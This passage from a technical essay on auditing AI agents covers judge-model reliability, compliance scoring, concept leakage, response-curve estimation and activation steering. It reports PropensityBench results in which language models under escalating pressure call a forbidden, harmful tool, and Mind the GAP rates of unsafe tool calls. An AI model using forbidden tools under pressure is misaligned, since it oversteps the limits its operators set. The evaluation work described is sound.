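These differences are small, and the best scale varied between tasks. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the scales' range more than their number of levels. It also had no yes-or-no condition.

The task mattered much more. On the 0 to 5 scale, the ICC between students and models was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, but only 0.517 for judging answers to open-ended questions. This difference is not visible in the pooled ICC of 0.853, so an auditor should report agreement separately for each concept and each kind of file.

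Repeating a judgement tests whether the judge is consistent. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, using narrow criteria. It gave the same verdict all five times in 99.2% of 510 judgements. That is excellent repeatability, but a judge that always made the same mistake would score just as well. *MoveBench* (2026), which tests sports and health coaching, notes that neither repeatability nor agreement with a human reference is enough to establish that scores are correct. It counts two scores as agreeing if they differ by at most 0.2, which is strict on a 0–10 scale but lenient on a 0–1 scale.

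Because the evidence is mixed, the safest approach is to collect ratings and split them into two categories later if that works better.

### Why a yes-or-no record conceals noise

Binary labels often look more reliable because they hide disagreements that don't cross the cut-point. In a constructed example, two judges score misconduct from 1 to 10, and each judge's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. They call a case a failure if its score is 7 or more. If q is the probability that one judge does so, the probability that the two disagree is

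$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2q(1 - q)$$

For a case with a true score of 6.8, q is 0.42 and the judges disagree on the binary label 49% of the time. For a true score of 9, q is 0.98 and they disagree 4% of the time. Their scores differ by an average of 1.1 points in both cases. Under binary labels, scores of 8.1 and 9.9 count as agreement, while scores of 6.9 and 7.1 count as disagreement.

The reported agreement therefore depends heavily on the choice of test cases. If half the cases have a true score of 2 and the other half have a true score of 9, the judges agree on 98% of them. If the true scores are spread evenly between 6 and 8, the same judges agree on only 59%. A company could make its judge look reliable by testing it on clear cases.

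When counting failures, a disagreement between 8 and 10 doesn't change the count, so high agreement on clear cases is an advantage. Near the cut-point, however, a single judge puts the case with a true score of 6.8 on the wrong side 42% of the time. Averaging 25 independent scores reduces this error rate to 16%, while a majority vote of 25 yes-or-no labels reduces it only to about 21%. Neither method helps if all the judges misread the scale in the same way.

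### Adding up yes-or-no questions

An auditor can also get a graded score from several narrow questions. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes GOVLLM, software that uses language models to monitor whether other models comply with rules. Its test cases break each criterion into four yes-or-no questions. For transparency, they ask whether a response

- presents claims as coming from a human or a human expert
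- acknowledges its limitations
- separates facts from estimates
- suggests checking with a professional when the subject is sensitive.

The simplest graded score is the share of the four questions with a satisfactory answer. GOVLLM then combines its criterion scores, each between 0 and 1, into a total:

$$S = \sum_{i} w_i s_i$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the score on criterion i and the weights w<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. Suppose human oversight and transparency each have a weight of 0.4 and privacy has 0.2. A model that scores 1, 1 and 0 gets a total of 0.8, and so does one that scores 0.75, 0.75 and 1. To stop good scores from making up for a serious failure, GOVLLM also sets a minimum for each criterion and excludes any model that falls below one. A minimum of 0.5 would exclude the first model, despite its total.

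A transparency score of 0.75 means that a response met three quarters of the criteria, not that it is 75% compliant or has a 75% chance of being lawful. One response might get 0.75 because it didn't recommend seeing a doctor, and another because it claimed to be a doctor. Equal scores represent equal transparency only if every question matters equally, which nobody has shown. The count is easier to interpret if a yes to each question requires a yes to the one before it. For oversight, an auditor might ask whether a person sees the decision, whether they see it before it takes effect, and whether they can block it at that point. A count of two then always means that the person sees the decision before it takes effect but can't block it.

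Combining answers doesn't make up for a poor judge. Dussert had four small language models answer the questions for 49 cases, and compared their answers with reference answers based on guidance from regulators and security bodies. Over three question orders, agreement ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. The worst judge, Mistral 7B, was hardly better than chance, although the reasons it gave matched its own scores 92.7% of the time. Dussert points out that a judge can be perfectly reliable without being valid, for example by calling everything compliant.

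Changing the order of the questions reduced one judge's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. Dussert estimates the uncertainty at around 30 points either way because each criterion has only ten cases. Experts have not yet validated the reference answers, and larger models may do better. These percentages measure the judges' accuracy, though a reader could easily mistake them for rates of compliance.

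### Fuzzy-set calibration

Social scientists have a method between yes-or-no labels and raw ratings. In fuzzy-set analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for comparing cases, a case can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses three anchors: a value at which a case is fully out of the category, a crossover point where it is as much in as out, and a value at which it is fully in. A curve through memberships of about 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 then assigns a membership to every other value:

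$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{3(x - c)}{|a - c|}$$

Here x is the rating, c is the crossover, and a is the outer anchor on the same side of the crossover as x. Suppose an auditor decides that complaints rated 3 are clearly not grave, those rated 8 clearly are, and the crossover is 6:

| Severity | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in "grave" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

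This keeps the distinctions where the meaning of "grave" is in doubt and nearly removes them where it is clear. The auditor must also justify the anchors by what the ratings mean, rather than use the median of the cases collected. A membership of 0.27 means that the complaint is grave to a degree of 0.27, not that there is a 27% chance it is grave.

However, a difference in ratings that barely changes how well the word "grave" applies may still affect what the agent does. Agent C refers 75% of complaints rated 8 and only 15% of those rated 9, but their degrees of membership in "grave" are 0.95 and 0.99. On a graph of referrals against membership, this drop would take up only 4% of the scale, near the top. Memberships are useful for reporting results in familiar categories, but an auditor should estimate effects from the original ratings.

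### How a soft score can carry something else

The main technical objection to graded scores comes from research on concept bottleneck models. In these models, one stage predicts named concepts, such as "curved beak", from the input, and a second stage predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so that people can inspect and correct the reasoning. A hard concept has the value 0 or 1, while a soft concept can have any value in between. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that soft values can carry information other than the concept itself, which researchers call leakage.

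In a constructed example, someone trains a bottleneck model to predict the referral agent's decisions from the single concept "severe". Half of the complaints come from the hospital and half from the town hall, and half of each office's complaints are severe.

1. People label every training complaint as severe or not severe.
2. The first stage learns to give severe complaints a score above 0.5 and the others a score below it.
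3. Training both stages together also rewards the first stage for anything that helps to predict referrals. The office helps, so the scores shift slightly according to the office.
4. The second stage learns what each of the resulting scores means for referral.

| Complaint | Soft score for "severe" | Hard score | Predicted referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, town hall | 0.05 | 0 | 10% |
| Mild, hospital | 0.20 | 0 | 50% |
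| Severe, town hall | 0.80 | 1 | 30% |
| Severe, hospital | 0.95 | 1 | 70% |

The predicted rates are those for the soft scores. With a cut-point of 0.5, every severity label is correct, so the scores would pass a check of concept accuracy. But an auditor who read them as degrees of severity would conclude that raising severity from 0.20 to 0.80 reduces referrals from 50% to 30%. The hard scores give rates of 30% for mild complaints and 50% for severe ones, which is the correct effect, an increase of 20 points.

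Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c reveal about the answer y:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. In the example, knowing the true label reduces the uncertainty about referral by 3% and knowing the soft score reduces it by 17%, so the leakage is 0.14.

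Parisini and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting a model's predicted concepts. Two of their models, trained on pictures of simple shapes, had perfect accuracy for both concepts and answers. After they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model's answer accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%. The second model relied on information that the true concepts don't contain.

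This objection is strong against soft scores trained on yes-or-no labels, but weaker against graded measurement. If severity comes in degrees and the agent responds to them, a score that measures only severity will predict referrals better than a yes-or-no label does, and the improvement will be counted as leakage under the formula. The comparison should then use graded human ratings as the true concept. Parisini and colleagues attribute leakage partly to scores that can hold more information than the human labels, and consider an unrestricted numerical score arguably suitable for a continuous concept.

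### What hard concepts cost

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on soft scores. They froze the scores that models trained on the bird photographs gave for 112 concepts, and fitted a simple classifier to predict which of 200 species each picture showed. They then repeated this with the scores reduced to 0 or 1. The table also includes concept embedding models, a variant that attaches a list of numbers to each concept.

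| Model and training labels | Soft scores | Binary scores |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, labels for each picture | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding, labels for each picture | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Concept bottleneck, labels for each species | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding, labels for each species | 69.7% | 69.5% |

Binary scores lowered performance by 5.1 and 13.5 points with labels for each picture, but by less than one point with labels for each species. The experiment didn't train a model with hard concepts from the start, so these figures don't measure the effect of doing that. Part of the loss may also come from removing leaked information that the model should never have had.

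Making concepts binary doesn't necessarily stop leakage. When all pictures of a species have the same labels, the 112 yes-or-no answers together can act as a code for the species. Even with labels for each picture, the bottleneck model's binary scores gave 52.1% accuracy, while the annotators' yes-or-no labels gave only 37.5%. The annotators' labels are noisy, so this gap doesn't prove leakage, but something other than the recorded concepts may well be raising the model's accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also notes that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones. Parisini and colleagues say that hard models have no leakage, but they mean models whose two stages are trained separately on the true labels.

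### Recent remedies

Training the stages one after the other removes the direct incentive to hide information in the concepts. However, Parisini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained in sequence leak about as much as those trained jointly, because the second stage can still use whatever information the soft scores contain. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses sequential training and reports 72.09% accuracy on the bird photographs with 16 concepts and 73.75% with 112, but its term for the procedure, "zero-leakage", is too strong.

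Another approach, used in *Concept Flow Models* (2026), is to make leaking harder by arranging the decision as a tree and giving each branching point its own concepts. A tree with 50 branching points needs roughly 50 times as many meaningless random concepts to separate the classes as a flat model does. This limits how much unintended information a small set of concepts can carry, but it doesn't prove that a concept called "curved beak" responds to beaks.

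Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept's score to information from a small patch of the picture. The accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, and concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. Even then, a model trained on species labels often scored the wings and tail using the bird's head, because the head is a good clue to the species.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) offers a test for leakage that doesn't require a new model. It starts with the concepts least related to the answer and compares how well their true and predicted values predict that answer. If the predicted values do much better, they probably contain leaked information.

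An auditor who gets severity ratings from a judge model avoids the worst of this problem, as long as the judge wasn't trained to predict the agent's decisions and can't see them. The ratings can still reflect information other than severity, for example if the judge rates a complaint higher because it comes from a hospital. The auditor can reduce this by rounding the ratings to the anchored levels, and can check for it by testing the judge on altered files. Removing the description of the harm should lower the rating, and changing only the name of the office should not affect it.

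## Estimating effects across the whole range

Once the severity ratings are trustworthy, an auditor who can run the referral agent should test it at every rating. This takes more trials than comparing "severe" with "not severe", but it measures the whole response curve.

### Testing every level

The auditor takes 100 complaints and rewrites each one at all ten ratings, keeping the office and everything else in the file the same. The agent then makes 100 decisions at each rating. The standard error of a referral rate is largest when the rate is 50%:

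$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

Every point on the curve therefore has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish agent A, whose referral rate rises steadily, from agent B, whose rate jumps at severity 5, and agent C, which stops referring the most severe cases. The best straight line through agent B's rates is 21 points too high at severity 4 and 21 points too low at severity 5, which is more than four standard errors in both cases. Agent C's rate drops by 60 points between severities 8 and 9.

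The standard error of 5 points assumes 100 different complaints. If the auditor runs ten complaints ten times each, and the agent always decides the same file the same way, each rating has only ten independent observations and the standard error can reach 16 points.

The wording of the rewrites also needs to vary, so that the auditor doesn't mistake the effect of one phrase for the effect of a level. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) varies the wording of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. It crosses eight kinds of prompt with three levels of clarity and three wordings of each, and keeps the user's request the same in all 72 combinations.

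Testing even one level between the extremes adds information. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports how often six models made only safe tool calls under three system prompts: one that encouraged using tools, a neutral one, and one that stressed safety. Across the prompts, the rate ranged from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 95% for Claude. After a correction for multiple tests, 16 of the 18 comparisons between prompts were significant. The two exceptions, for Claude and Kimi, compared the neutral prompt with the one that encouraged tools. Without the neutral prompt, the study couldn't have shown that the evidence for a change is weaker between those two prompts than between the neutral prompt and the one that stressed safety. But with only three prompts and no measured distance between them, it can't show whether the rate changes abruptly or gradually.

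Testing all ten levels is wasteful if the auditor already knows that the response is a straight line. The precision of the estimated slope depends on how far the tested ratings lie from their average. The mean squared distance from the average is 8.25 for all ten ratings and 20.25 for ratings 0 and 9 alone. If the noise is the same at every level, testing only the two ends therefore takes about 41% as many trials (8.25/20.25) for the same precision, or about 410 instead of 1,000.

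The two-level test would give effects of +90 points for agent A, +50 for agent B and −10 for agent C. All three are correct for a change in severity from 0 to 9, but none shows the shape of the curve, and agent C would look almost unaffected by severity. An auditor with a small budget could start with 30 trials at each rating, which gives standard errors of up to 9 points, and then add new files where the curve seems to bend.

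The levels can also describe a whole group of agents. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) borrows its design from drug trials and gives simulated groups of language-model agents different "doses" of alignment. It argues for measuring the whole group because a safety intervention can help in each individual case and still do harm overall. It cites, as an example, an economist's claim that car safety rules made crashes less severe but more frequent, because people drove less carefully.

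### Pressure that builds up in one conversation

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), the largest agent test with graded pressure, shows how easily a rising curve can be misread. It gave 12 language models a safe tool and a forbidden one for each task. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the system reported its own software as the cause.

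Each run starts without pressure, and the model then receives up to 12 messages, each more insistent than the last. In the runs about time, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The senders also become more important, from automatic notifications up to board members, so the pressure level combines at least two factors. A run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or completes all 12 levels without using it.

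| Model | Used the forbidden tool without pressure | Used it by level 12 | Average level of first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 |

If we record pressure as present or absent, its effect is 41 points for GPT-4o and 42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures had nearly reached their maximum by level 4, while GPT-4o's rose almost in a straight line. The binary effect hides this difference, which would matter to a company that expects only mild pressure.

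These are not response curves, however. Sehwag and colleagues count a run as a failure from the first forbidden call onward, so the cumulative rate can't fall. It would also rise if the pressure stayed constant, because the model faces the same temptation again and again. Suppose a model has a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 levels, regardless of the pressure. By the end it will have done so in

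$$1 - 0.953^{13} = 46.5\%$$

of the runs, almost exactly GPT-4o's figure. If some scenarios are more tempting than others, repetition alone would produce less than this. The same calculation therefore gives a ceiling on what repetition can explain for each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a ceiling of 39%, is the only one of the 12 models whose final rate is above it.

Pressure may still matter for the others. More than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. But the design can't separate the effect of a stronger message from the effect of one more message or one more failure of the safe tool. An auditor could separate them by starting a fresh conversation at each level, or by adding a control in which all 12 messages apply the same mild pressure.

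A curve also depends on the conditions under which the auditor measured it. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about it, o4-mini's final rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

### Fitting a curve

With ten ratings and 100 trials at each, the auditor may need only a plot of the ten rates. A fitted curve helps when each level has few trials, or when the variable is continuous, such as the size of a payment, and values rarely repeat.

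Monotone regression finds the rates that come closest to the measured ones without falling as severity rises. If the measured rates at severities 5, 6 and 7 are 48%, 55% and 51%, it replaces the last two with their average, 53%. It assumes that the curve never turns down, but nothing about how steep the curve is or whether it has steps.

A spline joins several polynomial curves smoothly at points called knots. For a cubic spline with knots κ<sub>k</sub>,

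$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2 + \beta_3 x^3 + \sum_k \gamma_k\, (x - \kappa_k)_+^3$$

where (x − κ<sub>k</sub>)<sub>+</sub> is zero below the knot. Auditors normally fit f to the log-odds of referral, which keeps the fitted rates between 0% and 100%. A spline can rise and fall, but it assumes that the response is smooth.

A change-point model makes the opposite assumption, that the rate is constant except for a jump:

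$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = x)) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } x < \kappa \\ b & \text{if } x \ge \kappa \end{cases}$$

The computer tries every possible value of κ and keeps the one that fits best. Here is what three of these fits would give if the auditor knew the three agents' true rates exactly:

| Model | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | +10 points per rating (correct) | +7.6 points per rating | +5.4 points per rating |
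| Monotone regression | Correct | Correct | The same curve as agent B |
| One change-point | Jump of 50 points at 5 | Jump of 50 points at 5 (correct) | Jump of 50 points at 5 |

Monotone regression averages agent C's rates from severity 5 to 9 into a flat 75%, which removes the collapse at the top. The change-point model fits the same threshold to all three agents, including agent A, which has none, because it always represents the data as a jump. A single cubic curve, which is a spline without knots, smooths out agent B's jump. It estimates 43% at severity 4 and 57% at severity 5, when the true rates are 25% and 75%. It then rises to 81% at severity 8 and falls again, although the true rates have no such reversal.

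The auditor should therefore fit at least one model that allows a jump and one that allows a gradual change in either direction, and compare how well they predict files not used to fit either model. Testing on new files also guards against the false alarms that come from searching many possible thresholds.

### A threshold or a steep gradient

A good fit to a jump still leaves open whether the behaviour changes at one value or very quickly over a short range. The way to find out is to test closer and closer to the supposed threshold. Suppose an agent refers 20% of payments of 9,000 euros and 80% of payments of 11,000 euros. These are the differences to expect from a threshold at 10,000 and from a steady gradient:

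| Payments compared (euros) | Threshold at 10,000 | Steady gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 11,000 | 60 points | 60 points |
| 9,500 and 10,500 | 60 points | 30 points |
| 9,900 and 10,100 | 60 points | 6 points |

Fifty trials at each amount would easily distinguish 60 points from 6. A ten-point rating has no values between 4 and 5, so the auditor would instead have to vary what the rating is based on, such as the size of the complainant's loss.

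A gradual curve can also be an average of sharp ones. Agent A's rates would look the same if it had a different exact threshold for each complaint. For example, it might refer a billing complaint from severity 7 upward and a medical one from severity 3. To check this, the auditor runs each complaint several times at each severity and plots a separate curve for each complaint. If most of these curves jump from near 0% to near 100%, the agent has thresholds, and the auditor can then investigate what determines where they lie.

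### Estimating the curve from logs

Sometimes an experiment is impossible. An auditor can't order a hospital to review fewer decisions, and the version of an agent that made last year's decisions may no longer exist. The logs can still give a response curve if the auditor has measured every confounder and every kind of case has some chance of occurring at every level, not just on each side of a cut-point. For background variables X and a graded cause T, the average outcome at level t is then

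$$\mu(t) = E\big[E[Y \mid T = t, X]\big]$$

where the outer average runs over all cases, and not only those that were at level t.

The generalised propensity score, which the economists Keisuke Hirano and Guido Imbens described for continuous causes in 2004, is the probability (or, for a continuous cause, the density) of a level given the background:

$$r(t, x) = f(T = t \mid X = x)$$

The simplest way to use it is to weight each case by 1/r, so that cases at an unusual level for their background count for more. In the referral logs, each office supplied half of the cases, but the hospital supplied 80 of every 100 cases rated 8. That rating is therefore four times as common at the hospital as at the town hall, and each town hall case gets four times the weight. With the referral rates of 70% and 30% from those logs, the weighted rate is

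$$\frac{80 \times 0.70 + 4 \times 20 \times 0.30}{80 + 4 \times 20} = 0.50$$

This is the correct rate for do(S = 8), while the unweighted rate was 62%. Hirano and Imbens proposed a regression instead of weights. The auditor models the outcome as a function of the level and the score. Then, for each level t, they average the model's predictions over all cases, using the score that each case would have at t.

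Either approach fails if the model for the score is wrong. A doubly robust estimate adds a second model, m(t, x), which predicts the outcome directly, and uses the weights only to correct that model's errors:

$$\hat\mu(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ m(t, X_i) + \frac{1\{T_i = t\}}{r(t, X_i)} \big(Y_i - m(t, X_i)\big) \right]$$

The term 1{T<sub>i</sub> = t} is 1 for cases at level t and 0 for the rest. For a continuous cause, a weight that shrinks with distance from t replaces it. The estimate is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the model behind the weights is right. Suppose the outcome model leaves out the office and predicts 62% for every complaint rated 8, which is 8 points too low for the hospital and 32 points too high for the town hall. With correct weights, the offices count equally, so the correction is (8 − 32)/2 = −12 points and the estimate is 50%.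 If the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero within each office, so the estimate is still 50%.

Neither model can supply missing data. If the town hall has never sent a complaint rated 9, the logs don't show how the agent would treat one, and any figure for do(S = 9) is an extrapolation. If it has sent three, those three represent half of all cases, and a single unusual decision can change the estimate substantially.

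A policy that shifts every case slightly asks less of the data. The auditor estimates

$$\psi(\delta) = E[m(T + \delta, X)]$$

the average outcome if every case had a value δ higher than it really did. This requires comparable cases only a little above each observed value. In the example of the five groups of sites, which review between 10% and 90% of their decisions, suppose nothing confounds the comparison. If each group reviewed 20 points more and the top group stayed at 90%, the rates of rule-breaking would be 16%, 12%, 8%, 4% and 4%. The average would fall from 12% to 8.8%. No site has to imitate one that is completely unlike it, and a regulator could plausibly ask for a change of this size. The price is that ψ doesn't show what would happen at any particular level.

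### A pretrained model for response curves

Choosing and fitting these models takes skill, and different choices give different curves. In *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments*, Stith, Barath and colleagues (2026) trained a single neural network, CCPFN, to do both the choosing and the fitting. It was trained on datasets simulated by randomly generated neural networks, with known response curves. It can then estimate the response curve for each kind of case in a new table of records without further training.

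The tests of CCPFN used six datasets with invented outcomes, so the true curves were known. For error across the whole curve, CCPFN had the best average rank of nine methods, 2.8, but it came first on only two datasets. A general-purpose model for tables, with no causal training, was close behind at 3.3. A method based on the generalised propensity score averaged 6.8, and its error was about ten times as large as CCPFN's on a dataset about doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

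CCPFN did worse at finding the best dose for each individual. Its average rank was 6.0, fifth of twelve methods, while ADMIT, a network that has to be trained on each dataset, averaged 2.2. A curve can be accurate overall and still have its peak in the wrong place. An auditor looking for the severity at which referrals start to fall also has to locate a particular point on the curve, so a low average error is not much reassurance.

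CCPFN was trained on simulated data with no unmeasured confounders. Stith and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on the assumption that real data has none either, which nobody can verify in practice. If the logs don't record which office a complaint came from, CCPFN can't correct for differences between offices.

### Gradual changes to a single case

All of these methods average over cases. A regulator may instead ask why the agent decided one particular complaint itself, and the auditor can answer by changing that complaint step by step. Penzel and Denzler, who gradually darkened the fur in pictures of animals, summarise such a series in one number. Let F(x) be the model's output when the property has value x. Their score is the average size of the gradient over the tested values:

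$$E\big[|\nabla_x F|\big] \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |\nabla_x F(x)|$$

A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

The method extends the causal concept effect. If the property has only the values 0 and 1, the only change to measure is F(1) − F(0), so the score is the size of the binary effect on that case. If we keep the sign and average over many cases, we get the causal concept effect.

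With more values, the sign makes a large difference. The signed changes from one rating to the next cancel out, except at the ends:

$$\frac{1}{9} \sum_{x=0}^{8} \big[F(x+1) - F(x)\big] = \frac{F(9) - F(0)}{9}$$

For agent C, this average is −1.1 points per step, because its rate is 25% at severity 0 and 15% at severity 9. The average size of the changes is 16.7 points, because the rate rises by 70 points and then falls by 80. For agents A and B, which never reverse, the two averages are equal, at 10 points for A and 5.6 points for B. A large gap between the two averages therefore indicates a reversal. Neither average can show a threshold, since a single jump of 50 points gives the same result as a steady rise of 50 points.

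For one picture, the image classifiers trained on biased data had fur-colour scores of 0.0109 and 0.0110, and the unbiased classifier had 0.0099. These scores are nearly equal, but only the biased classifiers changed their answer from one animal to the other, so an auditor has to plot the outputs as well as calculate the scores.

Noise inflates the score, because random ups and downs both count as change. Suppose an agent ignores severity and refers half of all complaints. With 100 trials per rating, the measured rates at neighbouring ratings will differ by an average of 5.6 points by chance, which is as much as agent B's true score. Penzel and Denzler therefore compare the score with those from 10,000 random shuffles of the values. Shuffling a steady rise makes neighbouring rates differ by more, so a real trend has an unusually low score compared with its shuffles. An auditor who can read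 the probability the model gives to "refer" can avoid most of this noise.

A statistically significant effect can still be very small. In the same experiment, darkening the background had a significant effect on all three networks, although one of the scores was only 0.00006.

### Editing a graded concept inside the model

Rewriting a complaint changes its words as well as its severity. An auditor with access to the model's internals can instead edit the model's representation of severity and leave the text unchanged. Most earlier work of this kind edited concepts with two states, such as singular and plural. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) developed a version for graded concepts in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*.

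Their concept is verb bias. English speakers can write "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and each verb leans towards one of these structures to some degree. The researchers give each verb a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model always prefers the version with "to". People and language models are more likely to use a structure after reading a sentence that has it. Linguists call this priming, and the verb's bias affects how strong it is.

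The main experiment, on Llama-2-13B, goes as follows:

1. Record the model's activations at the verb after it has read example sentences with a given verb and structure, and average them over ten such texts. The result is a steering vector, which the researchers can add to the activations for a new sentence. With 22 verbs and two structures, they made 2,200 of these, each with 5,120 numbers.
2. Use principal component analysis to reduce each vector to the 50 numbers that capture most of the variation, and put them on a common scale. Call the result z.
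3. Fit a beta regression, which is designed for values between 0 and 1, to predict the verb's bias b from z: g(b) = β<sub>0</sub> + β·z. The function g stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line.
4. Choose a target value b* and make the smallest change to z that gives it.
5. Convert the edited vector back to 5,120 numbers, add it to the activations for a new sentence, and measure which structure the model prefers.

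The smallest change in step 4 follows the direction of β:

$$\Delta z = \frac{g(b^*) - g(\hat b)}{\lVert \beta \rVert^2}\, \beta$$

where b̂ is the value that the regression predicts before the edit. In a constructed example with only two components, β is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and g is the log-odds. Raising the bias from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the log-odds from −0.85 to 0.85, a difference of 1.69, so the edit is 1.69 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.02, 1.36). In the experiment, the researchers changed only the five most influential components.

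With the vectors unchanged, verbs that leaned towards "to" pushed the model more strongly towards "to" in the next sentence. Flipping each verb's bias from b to 1 − b reversed this relation, and setting every verb's bias to the same extreme, 0 or 1, nearly removed the differences between verbs. This pattern is much better evidence than a single successful edit, because an edit that merely disturbed the model might weaken the relation but would be unlikely to reverse it.

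The evidence is weaker for the early layers. The edits already worked at layer 5, but up to about layer 7 the regression poorly ranked verbs that were not in its training data, so the early edits may depend on peculiarities of these 22 verbs. From about layer 10, the rank correlation for such verbs was around 0.8.

For the referral agent, the auditor would fit the regression to the severity ratings and make the same three comparisons. If the agent relies on the edited representation, flipping severity should reverse its response curve, and setting every complaint's severity to 9 should flatten it.

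### A signal that is present but unused

A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why a successful edit isn't enough. In people, and in language models that read the example sentences normally, a surprising structure primes more strongly than an expected one. This suggests that the reader learns from an error signal, the gap between the structure the verb led them to expect and the one that occurred. The experiment defined this error as e = b − s, where b represents the expected structure and s the one that occurred, with s equal to 1 for the structure with "to" and 0 for the other.

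The steering vectors contain this signal. A regression predicted it for unseen verbs with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. From layer 15 onward, editing it shifted the model's preferences largely as an error-based account would predict. But the unedited vectors don't produce the effect that the signal is supposed to explain. With them, surprising examples prime less strongly than expected ones.

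The model can thus respond to the error signal when someone edits it, although the signal doesn't normally drive the vectors' effect. An auditor could make the same mistake with severity, because editing a severity direction might change the agent's decisions even if the agent normally bases them on the "urgent" flag. The auditor should therefore also check that the unedited representation predicts the agent's decisions in the expected way.

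Zhou and colleagues limit their negative result to vectors extracted at the verb. At that point, the model hasn't yet processed the words that reveal the example's structure, so a usable error signal may appear later in the sentence. They also warn that their error variable largely reflects which structure occurred and only partly how surprising it was.

### What steering strength measures

Many auditors will use a simpler edit. They find a direction v in the model's activations that is associated with a concept and add it with strength α, so that the activations h become h + αv. The strength α is not necessarily the amount of the concept, so a plot of behaviour against α may not show how behaviour changes with that amount.

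This works well in favourable conditions. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction that separated statements an open model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) supported from those it opposed. As they steered the model more strongly along this direction, its ratings of such statements on a scale from 0 to 9 rose. The direction also strongly affected choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana", which was a good control.

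The same experiments reveal two problems. First, the direction came from questions about values but was almost identical (correlation 0.995) to the one that separated true from false statements. Pushing along it also made the model argue for false claims, such as that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. An auditor who has found a "severity" direction should therefore test it on questions unrelated to severity. Second, strong pushes damage the model's reasoning. When Lu and colleagues had the model discuss controversial statements, the share of sound arguments declined towards the extremes and was 37% at the strongest positive setting. A reversal at high strength may therefore just mean that the model has stopped working properly.

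The same strength can also have very different effects in different texts. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the effect of a small push on the probability of words that express a concept is approximately a product of three factors:

$$\text{effect} \approx \sigma_p(J_h v) \times \sigma_p(r_c) \times \mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, J_h v)$$

Here J<sub>h</sub>v is the change that the push causes in the model's scores for each possible next token, r<sub>c</sub> is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the others, and p is the model's current probability for each token, used as the weight. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, measures how much the concept's probability can change in this text. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours tokens that express the concept.

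In tests with four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, compared with texts where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. When alignment was low, adding a concept's direction could suppress that concept. Adding the same direction with the same strength to two complaints can therefore change their severity by different amounts.

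Responsiveness also affects the shape of the curve. If words for the concept have a total probability q, the second factor is √(q(1 − q)), which is largest when q is 50% and close to zero when q is near 0% or 100%. Suppose each increase in strength adds 2 to the log-odds of referral, starting from −4. The probability of referral then goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle steps add 38 percentage points each and the outer two only 10 each, although all four add the same amount to the log-odds. An auditor could easily mistake the steep middle of the curve for a behavioural threshold.

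Shafran and Geva varied the steering strength widely and had a judge model score the text's fluency at each setting. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern, so an auditor needs to compare against random directions at the same strength to find out how much of an effect is specific to the concept.

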